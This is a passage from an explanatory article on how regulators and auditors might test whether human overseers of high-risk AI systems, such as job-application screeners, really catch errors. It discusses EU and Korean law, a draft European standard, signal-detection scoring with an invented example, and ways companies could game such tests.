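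In the EU, by contrast, human involvement has no effect on whether a system is high-risk, according to the Commission's draft guidelines as described in Mondaq's *EU AI Act*. A Californian business therefore has more to gain than an EU one from claiming that its reviewers are competent, so it is more important that somebody tests the claim in California.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, puts its duties on the business. For "high-impact" systems, including those for hiring and loan screening, the business must have people manage and supervise the system. It must also plan how to explain the results, the main criteria behind them and the training data, as far as this is technically feasible. The statute itself says little about what the supervising people must understand. Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa also require human involvement in some automated decisions,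 but less specifically than the EU does, according to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*

The Korean law requires explanations only as far as technically feasible, and Article 14 uses the words "when technically feasible" to limit the oversight measures that a provider must build into a system. Neither limit applies directly to what overseers must understand. A provider might truthfully say that it can't explain a particular rejection, but it could hardly claim that it was infeasible to tell overseers about errors it had found in its own tests.

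### The draft European standard

The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 cover which systems are high-risk, so they do little to clarify "properly". A European standard could do more. A provider that follows a harmonised standard, meaning one listed in the EU's Official Journal, is presumed to comply with the law, as Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) explains.

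The draft standard on human oversight, Part 3 of a series, appeared in August 2026 and was open for comment until 7 October. AESIA had directed readers to Part 1, but CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* now describes Part 1 as covering only logging.

The table of contents in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German edition of the draft, lists clauses on testing for automation bias, interpreting outputs, training material, reaction times and overload. It also lists a clause on the "technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention", so the drafters evidently expect some systems to be too fast for a person to stop in time. No heading covers testing whether overseers understand a system's capacities and limitations, although such a test could fall within the clauses on training or automation bias.

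The draft also distinguishes between reviewing results afterwards, responding to alerts, and monitoring continuously, which call for different abilities. Someone who responds to alerts mainly has to interpret them and decide what to do, because the software has already detected the anomaly, whereas someone who monitors continuously has to notice it first.

### From a checklist to an experiment

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, by Markus Langer, Veronika Lazar and Kevin Baum, describes a range of possible tests. The simplest is a checklist. An auditor confirms that overseers have been adequately trained and told about automation bias, and that the system has a stop button. This is quick and cheap, but a company could pass while its overseers miss most errors. An auditor could also keep adding items to the list indefinitely, such as a particular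 skill or a maximum shift length.

The most demanding test is an experiment in which overseers monitor the system for a set time while researchers measure whether the overseers detect bad outputs, intervene when they should and override decisions correctly. A company could also compare two versions of a dashboard this way. But running the experiment would require people with experience in psychology or human-computer interaction, which many small firms lack. Results from a hospital may not apply to a bank, and the experiment may need to be repeated when the model is updated or the staff changes.

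Langer, Lazar and Baum suggest starting with a checklist and adding an experiment if the results aren't clear enough. But a fully ticked checklist looks clear, so the worst cases might never reach the experiment. It would be safer to decide whether to run the experiment based on how much harm an undetected error could do.

Langer also helped organise a week-long seminar on oversight at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science, in the summer of 2025. Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, in *Challenges of Human Oversight*, outline the framework that came out of it. It separates the task the AI performs from the task of overseeing it, and considers the people who oversee, the layers of oversight and the design of the tools and working conditions that support them. The participants proposed measures for each part:

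- **The organisation:** its documentation, costs and overall success.
- **The overseers:** their knowledge of the field, the model and their own task, as well as their motivation, efficiency and mental workload.
- **The AI system:** how well it performs with and without oversight.
- **The support tools:** how well they detect problems and how easy they are to interpret.

For interventions, the proposed measures also include the time to resolution and whether the overseer followed the agreed procedure. Comparing results with and without oversight is especially useful because it shows whether the overseer improves them. A company could score well on documentation and knowledge and still get worse decisions with an overseer than without one.

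### A test with 200 job applications

The numbers in this example are invented. An auditor gives three employees the same 200 applications with the screener's results. The auditor has confirmed that 180 results are correct and has planted errors in the other 20. The employees flag every result they think is wrong. They have also taken a 20-question quiz on the manual.

| | Quiz score | Errors flagged (of 20) | Correct results flagged (of 180) | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Sensitivity (d′) |
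|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 14 | 14 | 18 | 70% | 10% | 1.81 |
| Ben | 16 | 18 | 81 | 90% | 45% | 1.41 |
| Carla | 19 | 8 | 9 | 40% | 5% | 1.39 |

The hit rate is the share of errors that an employee flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct results that they flag. The test needs both, because an employee could get a perfect hit rate by flagging all 200 applications, or a false-alarm rate of zero by flagging none.

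Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study tasks like finding tumours on scans, combines the two. It assumes that every result arouses some suspicion, that errors arouse more on average, and that suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width for errors and for correct results. An employee flags anything above a personal threshold. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. For Ana, it is

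$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate}) = z(0.70) - z(0.10) = 0.524 - (-1.282) \approx 1.81,$$

where $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. A d′ of 0 means that an employee can't tell errors from correct results at all. (In medicine, "sensitivity" usually means the hit rate alone.)

Ben and Carla are about equally good at telling errors from correct results, but Ben flags almost half of the results and Carla flags very few. Telling Carla to be more suspicious would raise both her hit rate and her false alarm rate. Ana is better than either of them at telling errors from correct results.

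The quiz ranks them in a different order. With a pass mark of 15, Carla would pass and Ana would fail. Carla can answer a quiz question such as "How does the screener treat parental leave?" because the topic is in the question. In the test, she sees a CV with a 14-month gap and a cover letter that mentions a baby, and nothing prompts her to connect them. Ana notices the screener's weaknesses, even though she might not be able to list them. The quiz is still an easy way to check whether employees know what the screener is for.

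The share of correct judgements would be an even worse measure. Ana judges 176 of the 200 results correctly, or 88%, while an employee who flagged nothing would score 90%. Her false alarms also affect how the company should use her flags. If it automatically reversed every result she flagged, it would end up with 24 wrong decisions, 6 that she missed and 18 that were right before being reversed, compared with 20 without her. If a colleague carefully checked her 32 flagged cases and got them all right, only the 6 errors she missed would remain.

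### What the scores leave out

Twenty errors are too few for a precise result. Ana's true hit rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 48% to 85%. Halving this range would take about 80 errors, which means 800 applications at the same error rate. At two minutes each, each employee would need nearly 27 hours to review them.

The average can also hide a weakness. Suppose the manual describes 12 of the planted errors and doesn't mention the other eight. If Ana finds 11 of the 12 but only three of the eight, she can apply the manual's warnings but is poor at recognising new problems. An auditor who planted only errors from the manual would miss this weakness.

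Errors are also likely to be rarer in real work than in the test. If 1% of 10,000 results were wrong and Ana performed as she did in the test, she would flag 70 errors and 990 correct results. Only about one flag in 15 would mark a real error, and she might well start to flag fewer results. In a 2005 laboratory study of visual search, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. A test in which a tenth of the results are wrong may therefore overestimate the share of errors Ana would catch in real work.

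The test also covers only single applications. The Dagstuhl group that discussed recruitment wanted overseers to monitor overall performance too, for example to detect long-term discrimination. An auditor could test this by simulating a month in which the share of applicants over 50 who get an interview falls from 30% to 18%, and recording whether and how soon the employee notices. The group found it hard to say what a "safe state" is for a recruitment system, but an employee who stops the screener should at least know who will read the applications instead.

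The auditor also has to know the right answer. That is easy for a misread degree but much harder for fairness, which has several definitions that a system can't always satisfy at once. Planted errors will therefore tend to be clear-cut, and employees could do well on them without being able to recognise a disputed kind of unfairness.

### Can companies game the tests?

A provider that wants its product to look easy to oversee could plant obvious errors. AESIA's forced error mode allows this because the provider builds it. An independent auditor could choose the errors instead and draw some of them from real complaints. Changing the errors every year would also make it less useful to train employees on old test questions.

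Employees may also try harder when they know they are being tested. Airports deal with this by having software insert images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage and tell the screener afterwards. AESIA wants forced errors confined to test environments, because one in live use could lead to a real mistake. A recruitment system could avoid that risk by placing invented applicants in the ordinary queue and preventing their cases from leading to any decision.

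Even a practical test can become a box-ticking exercise. The documents AESIA suggests include manuals describing the forced error function but not the results of using it, so a company could have complete paperwork for a test that all its employees failed. Asking for hit rates and false-alarm rates would partly solve this, provided that the company also had to report failed attempts and couldn't keep repeating the test until somebody passed.

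A good test result doesn't guarantee good oversight at work. The EDPS describes an algorithm that Polish job centres used from 2014 to 2019 to sort job seekers into three categories. Advisers could override it, but they had heavy workloads and too little training, and some managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. In an experiment the EDPS also cites, 1,400 professionals in personnel and lending were no more inclined to follow fair recommendations than unfair ones, and tended to put the company's interests first. The planted errors should therefore include some that would benefit the employer, such as a recommendation to reject a well-qualified applicant who seems likely to take parental leave.

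Records of real work can reveal some of these problems, but ordinary logs may not be enough. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (Janssen, 2026) argues that a log of an agent's actions can't establish whether a person could have intervened, because it doesn't show who had the authority to stop the agent or how much time they had. Janssen plans to test whether experts reach better findings with richer records, but has not yet reported results.

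### Who decides what is good enough?

Portugal's warning that vague terms let providers judge themselves also applies to tests. If the law only uses the word "properly", a provider can get a hit rate of 40% on a test and call that proper. Langer, Lazar and Baum similarly argue that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and a company can always claim afterwards that its approach was the best one possible.

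A single pass mark for every system would be arbitrary, though. A hospital might prefer someone like Ben, who misses few errors, and accept his many false alarms, but a company with 50,000 applicants might have too many false alarms to handle. The lawyers at Dagstuhl concluded that any threshold for sufficient oversight requires a value judgement.

The European standard could supply some of these judgements, but it may not cover everyone who affects the result. BSI's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the British notice of the draft, says the standard is mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service. Ana's employer decides how many applications she reads in an hour, and a provider can't test for that in advance. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) criticise the Act itself on similar grounds, arguing that its focus on providers doesn't adequately address how design and context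 cause automation bias.

Who writes the standard also matters, because if providers had a large say in a lenient standard, they would in effect still be judging themselves. In November 2026, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reported that the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, had called for more openness in how these standards are developed.

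The law could limit this discretion without setting a number. It could require the provider and the employer to state, before the test, which errors matter, how many of them an overseer must catch and how many false alarms are acceptable, and to give reasons that an authority can challenge. They might still choose a low target, but they couldn't promise a hit rate of 70% and then decide after the test that 40% was proper.
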